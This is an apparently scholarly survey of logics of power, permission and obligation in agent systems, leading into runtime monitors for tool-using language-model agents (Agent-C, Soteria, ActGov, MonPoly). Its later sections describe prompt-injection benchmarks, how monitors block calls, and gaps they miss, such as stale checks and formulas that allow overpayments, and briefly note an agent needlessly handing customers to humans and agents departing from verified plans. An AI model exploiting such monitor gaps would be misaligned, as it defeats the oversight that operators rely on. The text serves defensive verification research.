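This gap matters most in open systems, such as electronic marketplaces. *A Formal Specification of Dynamic Protocols for Open Agent Systems* (Artikis, 2010) uses the term for systems whose agents come from different developers with conflicting goals, and whose internal states nobody can inspect. Some of these agents will break the rules, by mistake or on purpose, so a specification has to cover what happens when they do.

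### Ability, permission and power

Suppose that in an online auction the auctioneer's message "sold" transfers a lot to the highest bidder. Three agents each have one of the three notions without the other two:

| Agent | Can it send "sold"? | May it? | Would the sale be valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bidder's program with a working connection | yes | no | no |
| A trainee who may practise, but whose connection is down | no | yes | no |
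| The auctioneer, whose connection is down and whom the auction house has told not to sell this lot | no | no | yes |

If the auctioneer's connection returns and it sells the lot despite being forbidden to, the sale stands and the auctioneer faces a penalty. A system would take the lot from an innocent buyer if it treated every forbidden sale as invalid, and would have no grounds for the penalty if it treated every valid sale as permitted.

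eFLINT, a language for writing norms, also distinguishes power, permission and obligation. *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (2025) notes that an agent may have the power to perform an action without having permission to do so. Signing a purchase agreement, for example, exercises a power because it creates an obligation to pay. eFLINT follows the jurist Wesley Hohfeld, who paired each duty with someone who can claim its fulfilment, and each power with someone whose legal position it can change.

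The logicians Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot analysed power using the idea that, within an institution, one thing can count as another. At an auction, for example, saying "sold" counts as a transfer when the auctioneer says it but not when a bidder does. Sileno observes in *Allowed, or enabled, that is the question* that computational systems generally treat permission to do something as the power to do it.

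In an operating system, a user without "permission" to write a file is unable to write it, so, as *Anchoring Distributed Agency* (2018) points out, the user is disabled rather than prohibited. File permissions are therefore powers. But controlling single acts is not enough, because acceptable acts can combine into an unacceptable result. A program with the powers to read salary records and send email could leak the records without exceeding either power. A prohibition can cover the combination. According to *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability* (2026), the frameworks now being actively developed for norm-governed agents still concentrate on duties and permissions and neglect power.

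Authorisation also depends on power. A doctor's signature authorises a night-time painkiller because the hospital has given doctors, but not visitors, the power to allow it.

### A protocol in C+

Artikis specified a protocol for programs that share one resource, such as a processor. A program "holds the floor" when it has exclusive use of the resource for a limited time. Programs called subjects request the floor, a chair assigns it, and a server carries out the holder's instructions.

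The specification is in C+, a language for describing actions and their effects. It has two sorts of basic symbol:

- Fluent constants stand for properties of a state. For example, holder(S) is true when subject S holds the floor, and best_candidate has a subject as its value.
- Action constants stand for what happens in a step from one state to the next. For example, assign_floor(C, S) is true of a step in which chair C assigns the floor to S.

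A state assigns a value to every fluent constant. A transition leads from one state to the next, and its label assigns a value to every action constant, so one transition can include actions by several agents. Action propositions are therefore true or false of transitions, rather than at worlds or over intervals.

The designer writes causal laws. "Caused F if G" relates properties of a single state. "Caused F if G after H" makes F true in the new state if G is true there and H was true of the old state or the transition. A transition belongs to the system only if the laws account for every fact in its new state. Most facts persist from one state to the next, which C+ handles with an inertia law, under which a property that keeps its value needs no other cause.

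Power and permission are fluent constants too, so they are properties of a state. Artikis defines the chair's power and permission to assign the floor as follows, in slightly simplified notation:

- powAssign(C, S) iff C is the chair, nobody holds the floor and best_candidate = S.
- perAssign(C, S) iff all of that is true and c_alloc(S) < 3.

The number c_alloc(S) counts how many times in a row S has received the floor. If the best candidate has had it three times running, the chair has the power to assign it a fourth time but no permission. A further law gives the penalty:

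assign_floor(C, S) causes sanctioned(C) if C is the chair and ¬perAssign(C, S)

The chair is obliged to assign the floor exactly when it is permitted to do so. A subject is always permitted to request the floor, but lacks the power to do so while an earlier request is pending. A second request then has no effect, and the subject is not penalised for making it. Ability plays no part because every agent in this protocol can perform every action at any time.

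These rules can leave the resource idle. Suppose the best candidate is the subject with the earliest request, and that subject has just had the floor three times. The chair is not permitted to assign the floor to this subject and has no power to assign it to anyone else. Unless the request lapses, the other subjects must wait until the chair breaks the rule or somebody changes it.

C+ has no accessibility relation for permission and no axiom like Oφ → Pφ. The designer defines what permission means, as with the predicate "safe" in the translated cancer logic. A designer can write rules that make an act both obligatory and forbidden, so testing the rules is important.

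### What the Causal Calculator can answer

The Causal Calculator, a program from the University of Texas, translates a C+ specification into propositional logic. It then uses a satisfiability solver, which looks for truth values that make a formula true, to find states or runs that match a query. Artikis used it for queries such as these:

| Query | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does a forbidden assignment of the floor always lead to a sanction? | Yes |
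| If subjects may use the resource only for the purpose they stated, can one ever have permission for another use? | No |
| Can an agent be both obliged and forbidden to propose a rule change? | No |
| Does a valid declaration that a vote has passed always change the rules? | Yes |

The results of the first query include states in which the subject now holds the floor and states in which it does not. If the subject holds the floor, the chair had the power to make the forbidden assignment. If it does not, the chair lacked the power as well as the permission, so it incurred a penalty for an act that did not assign the floor. The third answer is true by construction, because Artikis made permission a condition of the obligation to propose.

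The calculator can also work out every agent's current powers, permissions and obligations from a record of events, and a server could publish these to the agents. The calculator becomes slow when the transition system is large. Artikis also used a Prolog version of the event calculus, another logic of action, which processes records efficiently but has no facilities for proving general properties.

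### Changing the rules during a run

A fixed protocol may stop suiting its users, for instance when many new agents join. Artikis therefore lets agents vote on three parts of the specification, called degrees of freedom:

- The best candidate can be the earliest to ask, a random choice, a subject with a particular use in mind, or one without sanctions.
- The limit on consecutive turns can be three, six or nine.
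- The holder may use the resource for anything, or only for the purpose it stated.

These options give 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 possible specifications. Level 0 is the resource-sharing protocol, level 1 is a vote on the rules of level 0, and level 2 is a vote on the majority that level 1 requires. The rules of the top level are fixed.

Any subject has the power to propose a different specification if no vote at the next level is under way and the new specification has the required properties. Three of the 24 specifications lack these properties, because they give priority to subjects with a particular use in mind and then let the holder do something else. If another subject seconds the proposal and nobody objects, the change takes effect at once. If somebody objects, the agents argue and then vote.

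Subjects have permission to propose only some of the changes that they have the power to propose. The new specification must not be too far from the present one, according to a chosen measure of distance. Its expected utility, such as the speed at which subjects get the floor, must also reach a set threshold or exceed the expected utility of the present specification. When the present specification falls below the threshold, subjects are obliged to propose any change that they have permission to propose. If several changes qualify, every subject is obliged to propose each of them, but once one proposal reaches a vote, the other obligations are suspended.

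Artikis ran the system with a chair and six subjects. At the start, whoever asked first got the floor, and changing this rule required 75 per cent of the vote.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0–8 | Subjects 1, 2, 3 and 5 request the floor, in that order |
| 14 | Subject 3 proposes that level 1 votes need only a simple majority |
| 28–31 | The proposal passes at level 2, by five votes to one |
| 35 | Subject 5 proposes choosing the next holder at random |
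| 51–54 | The proposal passes at level 1, by three votes to two |
| 58 | The chair assigns the floor to subject 3 |

Subject 5 broke a norm at time 35 by proposing random choice. It had the power to make the proposal but not permission, because random choice had a lower expected utility than both the threshold and the existing rule. Subject 5 lost its vote as a penalty, but the proposal still passed with 60 per cent. The change to the voting rule at time 31 was decisive, because the proposal would have failed under the old 75 per cent rule even with subject 5's vote. Subject 5's ally got the floor ahead of two subjects who had asked earlier.

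A designer can prevent this by making the utility test a condition of the *power* to propose. Subject 5's message would then have had no effect. Artikis reserves this treatment for the inconsistent specifications and relies on penalties for the rest. Blocking every forbidden act makes a system rigid and may discourage agents from joining, and the blocking device can itself fail. The designer of an authorisation policy for a language-model agent also has to choose between preventing forbidden acts and penalising them.

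Artikis left out deadlines for simplicity, so the chair committed no breach by waiting until time 58, even if the floor was free all along and subject 1 was first in line until the rule changed.

### Permission when results depend on others

Subject 5 broke its norm alone, but responsibility is often less clear. Sergot (2008), in *The logic of unwitting collective agency*, gives the example of two agents at either end of a table with a vase on it. One lifts its end, the other does not, and the vase falls and breaks. Sergot's language, like C+, has separate propositions for states and for transitions, and it can mark a whole transition as not permitted. That does not show which agent was at fault, so Sergot added a component that picks out each agent's part in the transition. The logic can then distinguish an agent that did its best to comply, but failed because of the other, from one that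 could have complied and did not.

The same dependence on others makes permissions ambiguous. *Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems* illustrates this with the example of a large factory on a river. A small factory upstream can dump up to 60 grams of a pollutant a day, and the fish die if the two together dump more than 100. The city permits the large factory to dump any amount "as long as the fish is not killed". This could mean any amount that *ensures* the fish survive, up to 40 grams, or any amount that *admits* of their survival, up to 100.

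Combining this distinction with weak and strong permission gives four operators. With f for "the fish survive", they have these truth conditions:

- WA f: some permitted action admits of f.
- WE f: some permitted action ensures f.
- SE f: every action that ensures f is permitted.
- SA f: every action that admits of f is permitted.

For a small model, let the large factory choose between 20, 40, 80 and 120 grams, while the small one dumps either nothing or 60. Then 20 and 40 ensure survival, 80 only admits of it, and 120 rules it out. The four formulas depend on which amounts are permitted:

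| Permitted amounts | WA f | WE f | SE f | SA f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 40 | true | true | true | false |
| 20, 40, 80 | true | true | true | true |
| 40, 80, 120 | true | true | false | false |
| 80, 120 | true | false | false | false |

In the third row, a contract might require the factory to dump at least 30 grams. The factory can still ensure that the fish survive by dumping 40, so WE f is true. SE f is false, because dumping 20 grams would also ensure survival but the contract forbids it. In the last row, the minimum is 50 grams, so the factory cannot ensure that the fish survive and must rely on its neighbour dumping nothing.

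Under the more generous reading of the city's rule, the large factory may dump 80 grams. If the same rule applies to the small factory, it may dump 60 grams, since the fish would survive if the large one dumped 40 or less. If both dump these amounts, they comply with the rule and the fish die. A regulator can exclude this outcome with the formula ¬WA¬f, which means that no permitted amount leaves it possible for the fish to die. SE f is too weak, because it is also true when every amount is permitted.

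An action that ensures a result also admits of it, so WE f implies WA f, and SA f implies SE f. For a single agent whose actions each have one outcome, the operators in each pair are equivalent. In other settings, none of the four operators is definable from the other three. In particular, WA f is not equivalent to ¬WE¬f, even though an action admits of a result exactly when it does not ensure the opposite. WA f requires only one permitted action to admit of f, whereas ¬WE¬f requires every permitted action to do so. In the last row of the table, WA f is true, but ¬WE¬f is false because dumping 120 grams is permitted and ensures that the fish die.

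The proof that WA cannot be defined using the other operators uses a model with three states, s, t and u, in which a proposition p is true only at u. Every formula without WA is true either at u alone, at s and t, at all three states or at none. For one of the agents, WA p is true only at s and u, so no formula without WA is equivalent to it. Similar models prove the same result for the other operators.

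The paper also gives a sound and complete set of axioms for the four operators. Checking a formula takes time proportional to its length times the size of the model. The permissions cover only single steps, so they cannot express a rule that allows a child one ice cream a day, where eating one in the morning removes the permission for the afternoon.

### Power as control over the next moment's duties

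Rong and Ding (2025), in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, added time and duties to the logic of "seeing to it that". They evaluate formulas at a history and a numbered stage of that history. The main operators are:

| Formula | True at a stage of a history if |
|---|---|
| □φ | φ is true at this stage in every history with the same past |
| [a]φ | φ is true in all of those histories in which agent a makes the same choice now |
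| O_a φ | φ is true in all of those histories in which a makes an allowed choice now |
| Xφ | φ is true at the next stage |

There is also an "until" operator. At every stage each agent has at least one allowed choice, and any combination of the agents' choices is possible. An agent's current obligations are the same in every history with the same past, which gives the axiom O_a φ → □O_a φ. No agent's current choice can therefore change current obligations, but it can change obligations at the next stage.

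This leads to a definition of power. Suppose that b has offered to sell a phone to a. If a accepts, a must pay and b must hand over the phone. Before accepting, a has the power to bring these duties about:

◇[a]X(O_a[a]pay ∧ O_b[b]deliver)

The formula needs ◇ because *a* has this power whether or not *a* uses it, and it needs X because the duties do not exist yet.

Rong and Ding acknowledge two weaknesses. The choice of the next stage is somewhat arbitrary, since an act that creates a duty two stages later also exercises a power. More seriously, ◇ expresses what a can physically do, so the auctioneer whose connection is down has no power under this definition. They suggest another formula for such cases:

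□G([a]φ → Xψ)

This means that whenever a does φ, now or later, ψ is true at the next stage. It allows for a temporary loss of connection, but if a can *never* do φ, the conditional is vacuously true for every ψ, so an agent that is permanently cut off would have every power.

Under both formulas, agents also count as bringing about what would have happened anyway. If b will owe the phone at the next stage whatever anyone does, the formulas imply that every agent has the power to create that duty. Adding ¬□Xψ, which means that it is not already settled that ψ will hold at the next stage, excludes these cases.

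Because the operators nest, the logic can also state the two kinds of timed duty that the cancer logic's table of forms did not allow: O_a XX give puts the time on the dose, and XX O_a give puts it on the duty. For a loan with no repayment date, the borrower must pay interest until the principal is repaid:

(O_a[a]interest) U repaid

Each duty in the logic belongs to one agent, so the logic cannot require two agents to coordinate on a Nash equilibrium. Rong and Ding think the law should not require this either. The logic also leaves out the person to whom a duty is owed. "The seller owes the buyer a phone" and "the seller owes the buyer's sister a phone for the buyer" are written as the same formula, so the formula does not show who can release the seller from the duty.

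Rong and Ding proved that their axioms are sound and complete, and that a program can decide whether any given formula is valid. Their procedure may need memory that grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, so it is of theoretical interest only. They leave open how duties persist, so the logic does not imply that a seller who fails to deliver today must deliver tomorrow.

### Acts that create duties

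In *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus* (2026), Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap mainly study persistence. They want to represent contracts precisely enough for a program to reason about them. In the situation calculus, a situation is a history of actions, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing a in s. The frame problem is the difficulty of stating briefly what an action leaves unchanged. Raymond Reiter's solution gives each property a single axiom. The property is true after an action if the action makes it true, or if it was true before and the action does not make it false.

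Kalala and colleagues treat the deontic accessibility relation in the same way, so that actions can change which situations count as ideal. Obligation otherwise works as in standard deontic logic, with situations as the worlds. In their example, an agent that unlocks a door acquires a duty to get it locked again. Locking it ends that duty and creates another, to have the manager notified. Notifying the manager ends the second duty, and walking to the door affects neither. (As printed, the axiom for "locked" lets only the press of a button end that property, so the example needs a small correction.)

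Their main theorem has three parts:

- **Creation:** after an obligation-producing action, the associated property is obligatory.
- **Stoppage:** if a property is obligatory and is true after the next action, it is no longer obligatory.
- **Persistence:** if a property is obligatory and is false after the next action, it is still obligatory.

A seller who fails to deliver today must therefore still deliver tomorrow. But the stoppage rule does not suit duties to keep something as it is. If a door must stay locked overnight, the rule ends the duty as soon as the agent does anything that leaves the door locked.

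Attaching duties to properties rather than actions causes another difficulty. Suppose the agent locks up and notifies the manager on Monday, then unlocks and locks the door again on Tuesday. The second locking creates a new duty to have the manager notified. But "the manager has been notified" is still true from Monday, so whatever the agent does next ends the duty. Including the date in the property would prevent this.

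The proof of stoppage also has a gap. Kalala and colleagues find the ideal situations after a duty-ending action by performing the action in each earlier ideal situation and keeping the results where the required property is false. But notifying the manager always makes "the manager has been notified" true, so none are kept. The proof assumes that at least one remains. If none did, everything would be vacuously obligatory.

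One repair is to represent each duty directly as a property of situations, as Artikis does. Let due_F mean that there is a duty to make F true, and let a_F be the action that creates this duty:

due_F(do(a, s)) ↔ a = a_F ∨ (due_F(s) ∧ ¬F(do(a, s)))

The duty exists after an action if the action creates it, or if it existed before and F is still false. Creation and persistence follow directly from this rule, as does stoppage for every action other than a_F. The drawback, as in the translated cancer logic, is that due_F is only a label, so a duty to lock both doors does not imply a duty to lock the first unless the designer adds a rule for this.

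Kalala and colleagues also extended regression, Reiter's method of reasoning backwards. To find out whether the door must be locked after the agent unlocks it at time 10 and presses the button at time 20, a program rewrites the question to remove the second action and then the first. This leaves a question about the initial situation. They leave contrary-to-duty obligations, such as a fine for leaving the door open, to future work.

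Their obligation-producing actions bind only the agent that performs them, whatever its standing. This works for unlocking a door, but accepting an offer also binds the seller, and an order binds someone other than the person who gives it. To cover such acts, a designer could specify who holds each duty and require, as Artikis's protocol does, that whoever performs the act has the power to impose the duty. Without that requirement, a bidder's program could oblige the seller to deliver just by sending the message "sold".

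## Checking agents: from model checking to monitoring language-model agents

A rule about powers or duties is useful in practice only if somebody can tell whether an agent follows it. Checking this requires a formula that states the rule, something to test the formula on, and a test procedure. Model checking tests the formula on a model of the system, or on the program itself, and covers every possible run. Runtime verification tests it on a trace, the record of one run. It needs no model, but the result applies only to that run. The Causal Calculator that Artikis used can do both.

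### Checking what an agent believes

An exhaustive check is hard for a machine that moves around, because the model would have to include the world around it. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) avoided this by proving that an agent never deliberately chooses what it believes to be unsafe, rather than that nothing bad ever happens. Their agents are programs with explicit lists of beliefs, goals and plans, so a model checker can look up what the agent believes at each step.

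One of these agents controls a car's speed. It tries to reach the speed limit while keeping a safe distance from the car in front. With G for "always" and B for "the agent believes that", the requirement is:

G(accelerate → B safe)

Here "accelerate" means that the agent's latest action was to accelerate. The checker ran the agent's actual code on all 16 combinations of four inputs: whether the distance is safe, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is accelerating, and whether the driver is braking. These included those in which the driver brakes and accelerates at once. The formula was true in every run.

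This is almost the same as the corrected rationality axiom from the analysis of Air France 447, "if the pilot pulls, the pilot believes that s". Ahrenbach had to assume that the axiom held for a human pilot, whereas Dennis and colleagues could prove it for a program.

The formula does not show that the car avoids collisions, because it stays true even if a faulty sensor reports a safe distance and the agent accelerates into the car ahead. Other researchers had already proved that cars that obey the distance rule do not collide. Guaranteeing that the car avoids collisions requires that proof, the proof about the agent, and the assumption that the sensors are right. Dennis and colleagues see it as an advantage that their method makes such assumptions explicit.

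A second agent keeps a satellite in formation. With reliable thrusters, the checker explored 33 states in ten seconds. For a similar property with three thrusters that could fail, it explored 16,609 states in an hour and 19 minutes. The checks revealed sequences of events that the program did not handle, such as a thruster breaking again after a successful repair. Tests in simulation and on hardware had not exposed these sequences.

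A language model has no list of beliefs for a checker to look up, and nobody can explore all its possible outputs, but an observer can see the agent's tool calls. In each call, the agent produces the name of a function, such as "refund", with its arguments, and another program executes the call and returns a result. The rules in recent systems are therefore about tool calls.

### A refund policy and three traces

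Suppose a shop's agent may not refund an order before it has identified the customer. Let "Once φ" mean that φ is true now or was true at some earlier moment. The policy is then:

G(refund → Once identify)

The "until" operator would be too strong here. The formula ¬refund U identify requires an identification at some point, so a customer who only asked about opening hours would leave a trace that violates it.

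The formula also ignores whom the agent identified and whose order it refunded. A first-order version adds variables for orders (o) and customers (u):

∀o G(refund(o) → ∃u (owns(u, o) ∧ Once identify(u)))

The following traces are invented. Order 52 belongs to Lee.

| | Trace 1 | Trace 2 | Trace 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | identify: Lee | look up order 52 | identify: Kim |
| Step 2 | look up order 52 | refund order 52 | look up order 52 |
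| Step 3 | refund order 52 | identify: Lee | refund order 52 |
| First formula | true | false | true |
| First-order formula | true | false | false |

In trace 2, a monitor can report the breach at step 2, and the later identification does not undo it. Trace 3 satisfies the first formula even though the agent refunded Lee's order at Kim's request. This is why most useful policies about tool calls need variables.

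### Agent-C: checking each call before it runs

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built a system called Agent-C that enforces such policies while the agent works. Its specification language has five basic forms:

| Form | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Forall | Every call of a tool meets a condition |
| Exists | Some call of a tool meets a condition |
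| Before | A matching call of another tool comes before each call of this one |
| After | A matching call of another tool follows each call of this one |
| Seq | A call of one tool and a later matching call of another both occur |

When the language model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and translates the trace and the specification into first-order logic. A solver then looks for a way to complete the trace that satisfies the specification. If there is none, Agent-C rejects the call and has the model generate another. With open-weight models, it can discard just the faulty part of the output, while commercial models have to regenerate the call from the start.

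This test is a form of weak permission, ◇(φ ∧ N), with the possible completions of the trace as the worlds. A call passes if some completion satisfies all the norms. Suppose the agent must close every file it opens. Opening a file passes because the agent could close it later, but nothing ensures that it will. If the model tries to stop with a file still open, Agent-C marks the session as ended in error. The theorem that whole runs comply with the specification covers only runs that end normally.

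An After rule also cannot refer to the result of the later call. It can require the agent to call "close" but cannot require the file to end up closed, so it expresses what the agent ought to do rather than what ought to be the case.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 customer-service tasks for a shop and 50 for an airline. In this table, a task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the policy.

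| Model and benchmark | Runs within policy, without Agent-C | Completed, without Agent-C | Completed, with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, shop | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

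Every run with Agent-C was within policy, which was nearly inevitable because Agent-C rejects any call that would break the specification. The completion rates are more informative, because a system that blocked every call would also have perfect conformance. Completion rates rose in all six rows, though only slightly for the stronger models. For Qwen3-32B, the checks increased the average time per task by 44 per cent.

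### Soteria: checking the plan first

A monitor that rejects one call at a time may leave an agent stuck halfway through a task. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has the agent write a plan before it calls any tool. The plan is a flowchart whose steps are tool calls and whose branches depend on their results. An automatic prover checks that every call meets its tool's requirements, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every path through it satisfies the policy.

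For example, an airline's agent may cancel a reservation only after checking that the passenger has not yet flown any part of it. In one plan, the agent looks up the reservation, checks that the booking is less than 24 hours old and then cancels. The prover rejects the plan because the flight check is missing, and the model has to revise it. If no plan passes after several attempts, the agent proceeds with the best one it has. Whether or not a plan passed, a monitor checks each call during the run and blocks any that would violate the policy. The agent can then consult the plan for another way to proceed.

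He and colleagues tested Soteria with four language models on 207 tasks from three benchmarks. No run violated the specifications, while the best of the other methods reached 93 per cent conformance. These are the results for the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.6:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Completed without safeguards | Completed within policy, best other method | Completed within policy, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
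| Airline | 50 | 64.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Shop | 114 | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Files and documents | 43 | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

The large gain on the shop tasks comes mostly from the plan's advice on when to act. Without it, Opus often gathered all the information it needed and then passed the customer to a human. On the third benchmark, Soteria completed fewer tasks than the unguarded model, but the unguarded model broke a rule in more than half of the tasks it completed.

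He and colleagues also tested the system on the airline tasks with parts of it switched off. With checked plans but no monitor, only 80 per cent of GPT-5.4-mini's runs and 58 per cent of Gemini 3 Flash's conformed. A proof about the plan does not guarantee the agent's behaviour, because the agent can depart from the plan. Adding the monitor raised both figures to 100 per cent.

The evidence for Soteria's lead in completed tasks is weaker. In five repeated runs with GPT-5.4-mini, He and colleagues allowed three attempts at a plan instead of eight. Soteria completed 50.8 per cent of the airline tasks within policy, and AgentSpec, a simpler rule-based monitor, completed 48.0 per cent, but the confidence intervals overlapped. In the main experiment, Soteria also cost about four times as much as the unguarded model on these tasks.

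Other evidence suggests that blocking unsafe actions achieves little on its own. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of specification, verification and enforcement. In one of them, a system tested on the same family of customer-service benchmarks blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly. Agent-C and Soteria did much better, probably because they help the agent find an acceptable alternative.

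### What the trace records

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) checked recorded runs from existing security benchmarks, without running any agents themselves. They used MonPoly, a monitor for metric first-order temporal logic, which combines quantifiers over data with time limits, as in "the user consented within the last 24 hours".

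They wrote five general rules, for destructive actions, the removal of protections, payments, the sending of data to outsiders, and changes to devices or settings. The rule for destructive actions is:

∀a G(destructive(a) → Once approved(a))

One recorded run contains a database search, a read, a confirmation of the deletion, and the deletion. The approval comes before the deletion, so the formula is true. Another run sends data out without any recorded approval, which violates the corresponding rule.

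The five rules flagged 71.8 per cent of the 483 attacks in the STAC collection and 70.1 per cent of the successful attacks in another, AgentDojo. They also flagged 29.3 per cent of AgentDojo's harmless runs, too many for a monitor that blocks calls. Kekatos and colleagues traced these false alarms to gaps in the records.

| Recorded information | AgentDojo | STAC | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit approval | 0% of runs | 1.2% | 0.4% |
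| Recipient or payee | 38.8% | 58.4% | 5.8% |
| Time of each event | none | none | none |
| State before and after an action | none | none | none |

If approved(a) is false throughout every trace, the formula above is equivalent to ∀a G¬destructive(a). The rule was meant to separate authorised deletions from unauthorised ones, but it now bans all deletions, which a list of forbidden words could also enforce. AgentDojo could not have recorded approvals because each run has only one user message, at the start. In τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark on which Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C, the agent has to ask before it changes anything, and 52.5 per cent of 1,980 recorded runs contain the user's permission before the change.

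The formulas distinguish attacks from harmless runs better when the records contain more information. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, Kekatos and colleagues replaced the rule covering all payments with one covering only payments to recipients not already in the account's records. The share of harmless runs flagged fell from 44 to 24 per cent, while detection of successful attacks fell from 79.2 to 70.0 per cent. The false-alarm rates come from only 25 harmless runs, but in 700 harmless runs from many models the new rule removed 75 false alarms. To test rules with time limits, the researchers had to write logs themselves. Under a rule that consent lasts a day, MonPoly accepted a data export 12 hours after the user consented and flagged one after 48 hours.

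These gaps arise because the log records actions, such as tool calls, but not all properties. Properties, such as whether a user has agreed, a flight has departed or an order belongs to Lee, are logged only if something reads them and writes them down. In the refund formula, "refund" and "identify" come from the trace, but "owns" has to come from elsewhere.

Agent-C gets such facts by querying the tools' databases at the moment of the call. Soteria requires the agent to call a checking tool, so that the trace records the property as the tool's result. The formula therefore refers to the result of the check, and the property may have changed since. Suppose the agent checks at 10:00 that no flight has departed, the flight leaves at 10:20, and the agent cancels the reservation at 10:30. The trace still satisfies Soteria's formula. A time limit on the check would fix this, but only if the trace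 records times.

Consent is harder to check because no database contains it. Kamath and colleagues added a tool whose only function is to record the user's confirmation. A call to this tool in the trace is good evidence of consent only if the agent understood the user correctly.

Some rules concern what an agent says. In R-Judge, most of the unsafe records involve problems such as giving bad advice or disclosing private information in text. The five rules flagged 23.6 per cent of the unsafe records and 16.3 per cent of the safe ones.

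### Which operators survive

In all of these monitors, the norm is a formula with no operator O that the trace has to satisfy, like the integrity constraints in OaSiS.

All 98 of Soteria's specifications, which He and colleagues list in full, begin "for every call of this tool", so an agent that does nothing satisfies them all. Ninety-six restrict the call itself or require something to come before it, so they are prohibitions or rules of order. The other two require a later action, namely reading a file back after writing or editing it.

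A monitor cannot enforce these two rules by blocking a call, because an agent breaks them by failing to make one. Neither rule has a deadline, so the end of the task serves as one. Soteria checks in advance that every successful path through the plan includes the reading, and checks the trace again after the task. Agent-C's After rules work the same way at the end of a session. Its Exists and Seq rules can also require an action unconditionally.

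Authorisation has a clearer place in ActGov, a system that Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, designed to stop text from emails or web pages from redirecting an agent. Its policies have three layers:

- Task permissions list the tools and resources that the user's request calls for. ActGov blocks everything else.
- Hard invariants are prohibitions that apply to every task.
- Procedural obligations are conditions that must be met before certain calls, for example when it is uncertain where an argument came from.

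The first layer permits only what has been explicitly authorised, unlike weak permission, which permits whatever is not forbidden. An agent asked to summarise a report therefore has no authority to send email. The third layer sets conditions on actions, not obligations in the sense used so far. If a payment needs the user's approval, ActGov blocks it until the user approves, but the agent has no duty to ask for approval. The five "obligations" of Kekatos and colleagues are also conditions of this sort.

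ActGov derives its task permissions from the user's request and assumes the request is trustworthy. This suits a personal assistant, whose user can normally authorise what it does. It suits a shop less well, because a customer can ask for a refund on someone else's order. The shop also needs a rule about who can authorise what, such as the ownership condition in the refund formula.

In Soteria, recommendation appears only outside the formulas. Soteria normally shows the agent the remaining steps of its plan as recommendations, and the agent may depart from them as long as it violates no specification. For example, if a customer who is cancelling one reservation also asks about another, the agent can look it up even though the plan does not mention it. Soteria also has a strict mode that permits only the calls in the plan, so it would block the extra lookup.

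No operator ranks one acceptable call above another. "Safe" mostly means that a call violates no specification, which is normative safety in Bell and Huang's sense.

### From written policy to formula

All these results depend on whether the formulas capture the meaning of the written policies. The solver and the monitor cannot check this because they work only with the formulas. The conformance figures do not show it either, because conformance was also measured with formulas.

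Some of Soteria's specifications omit part of the rule they formalise. The airline's policy gives each passenger $100 for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. As printed, one formula requires the compensation to be either $100 or $50 times the number of passengers, and another requires an earlier check to have shown that a flight was cancelled or delayed. Neither connects the amount with the reason, so a payment of $200 to two delayed passengers satisfies both formulas, although the policy gives them only $100 in total. Similarly, the agent is supposed to read a file back to verify it, but the formula requires only that it read the file.

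Two teams can also translate the same rule differently. The shop's policy requires the agent to confirm the customer's identity, by email or by name and postcode, before any task. The formula that Kamath and colleagues give as an example, which covers reading an order, accepts only a lookup by email that found the order's owner. The corresponding formulas of He and colleagues cover changes to an order and accept either kind of lookup. As printed, they do not require the lookup to have found anyone, although a separate formula requires the order to belong to a customer whose profile the agent has retrieved.

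Few researchers have measured how often translations go wrong. Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck of the field. On one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. They note that such translations are usually well formed, so a grammar check alone would accept them. These figures may not carry over to temporal logic. Dantas and colleagues also give seven of their nine main findings the lowest grade of certainty, because each rests on one or two studies in narrow fields.

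Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write Agent-C specifications from the shop's policy. An agent using them matched one using the handwritten specifications on conformance and on the share of tasks completed. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one agent model on one benchmark. The two sets of formulas were not identical, so they could still give different verdicts on other traces.

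For Soteria, a language model drafted the specifications, and people then compared them with the policy clause by clause. This took a few hours per benchmark. He et al. corrected some wrong formulas and added missing ones while auditing the results, but they do not report how many. That number would have helped show how often errors remain after human review.

The predicates need translating as well as the rules. Before MonPoly can apply a rule about destructive actions, each tool has to be classified as destructive or not. Kekatos and colleagues classified tools by keywords in their names, and the results exactly matched the human-assigned classes for 47 of 54 names. One early error came from the keyword "ack", short for "acknowledge", which also occurs in "Slack", so the program classified some messaging tools as approvals. After they corrected this and a similar error, detection on AgentDojo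 rose from 61.6 to 70.1 per cent, with no change to the formulas.

ActGov checks its policies before use. A language model proposes rules, and a solver searches for a situation in which the rules would allow something that a list of security requirements forbids. Administrators review the result. The check can reveal a conflict or a gap between the rules and the requirements, but people have to translate the requirements too. At runtime, a language model also supplies some of the facts that the rules refer to, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source, and the solver's proof does not cover the model's mistakes.

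To test a translation directly, researchers would ask people who had read only the written policy to judge a sample of traces, including some that the monitor had accepted. They would then count how often these judgments disagreed with the monitor's. A reviewer who had read the airline's policy would notice the $200 payment, which running the monitor could not reveal.
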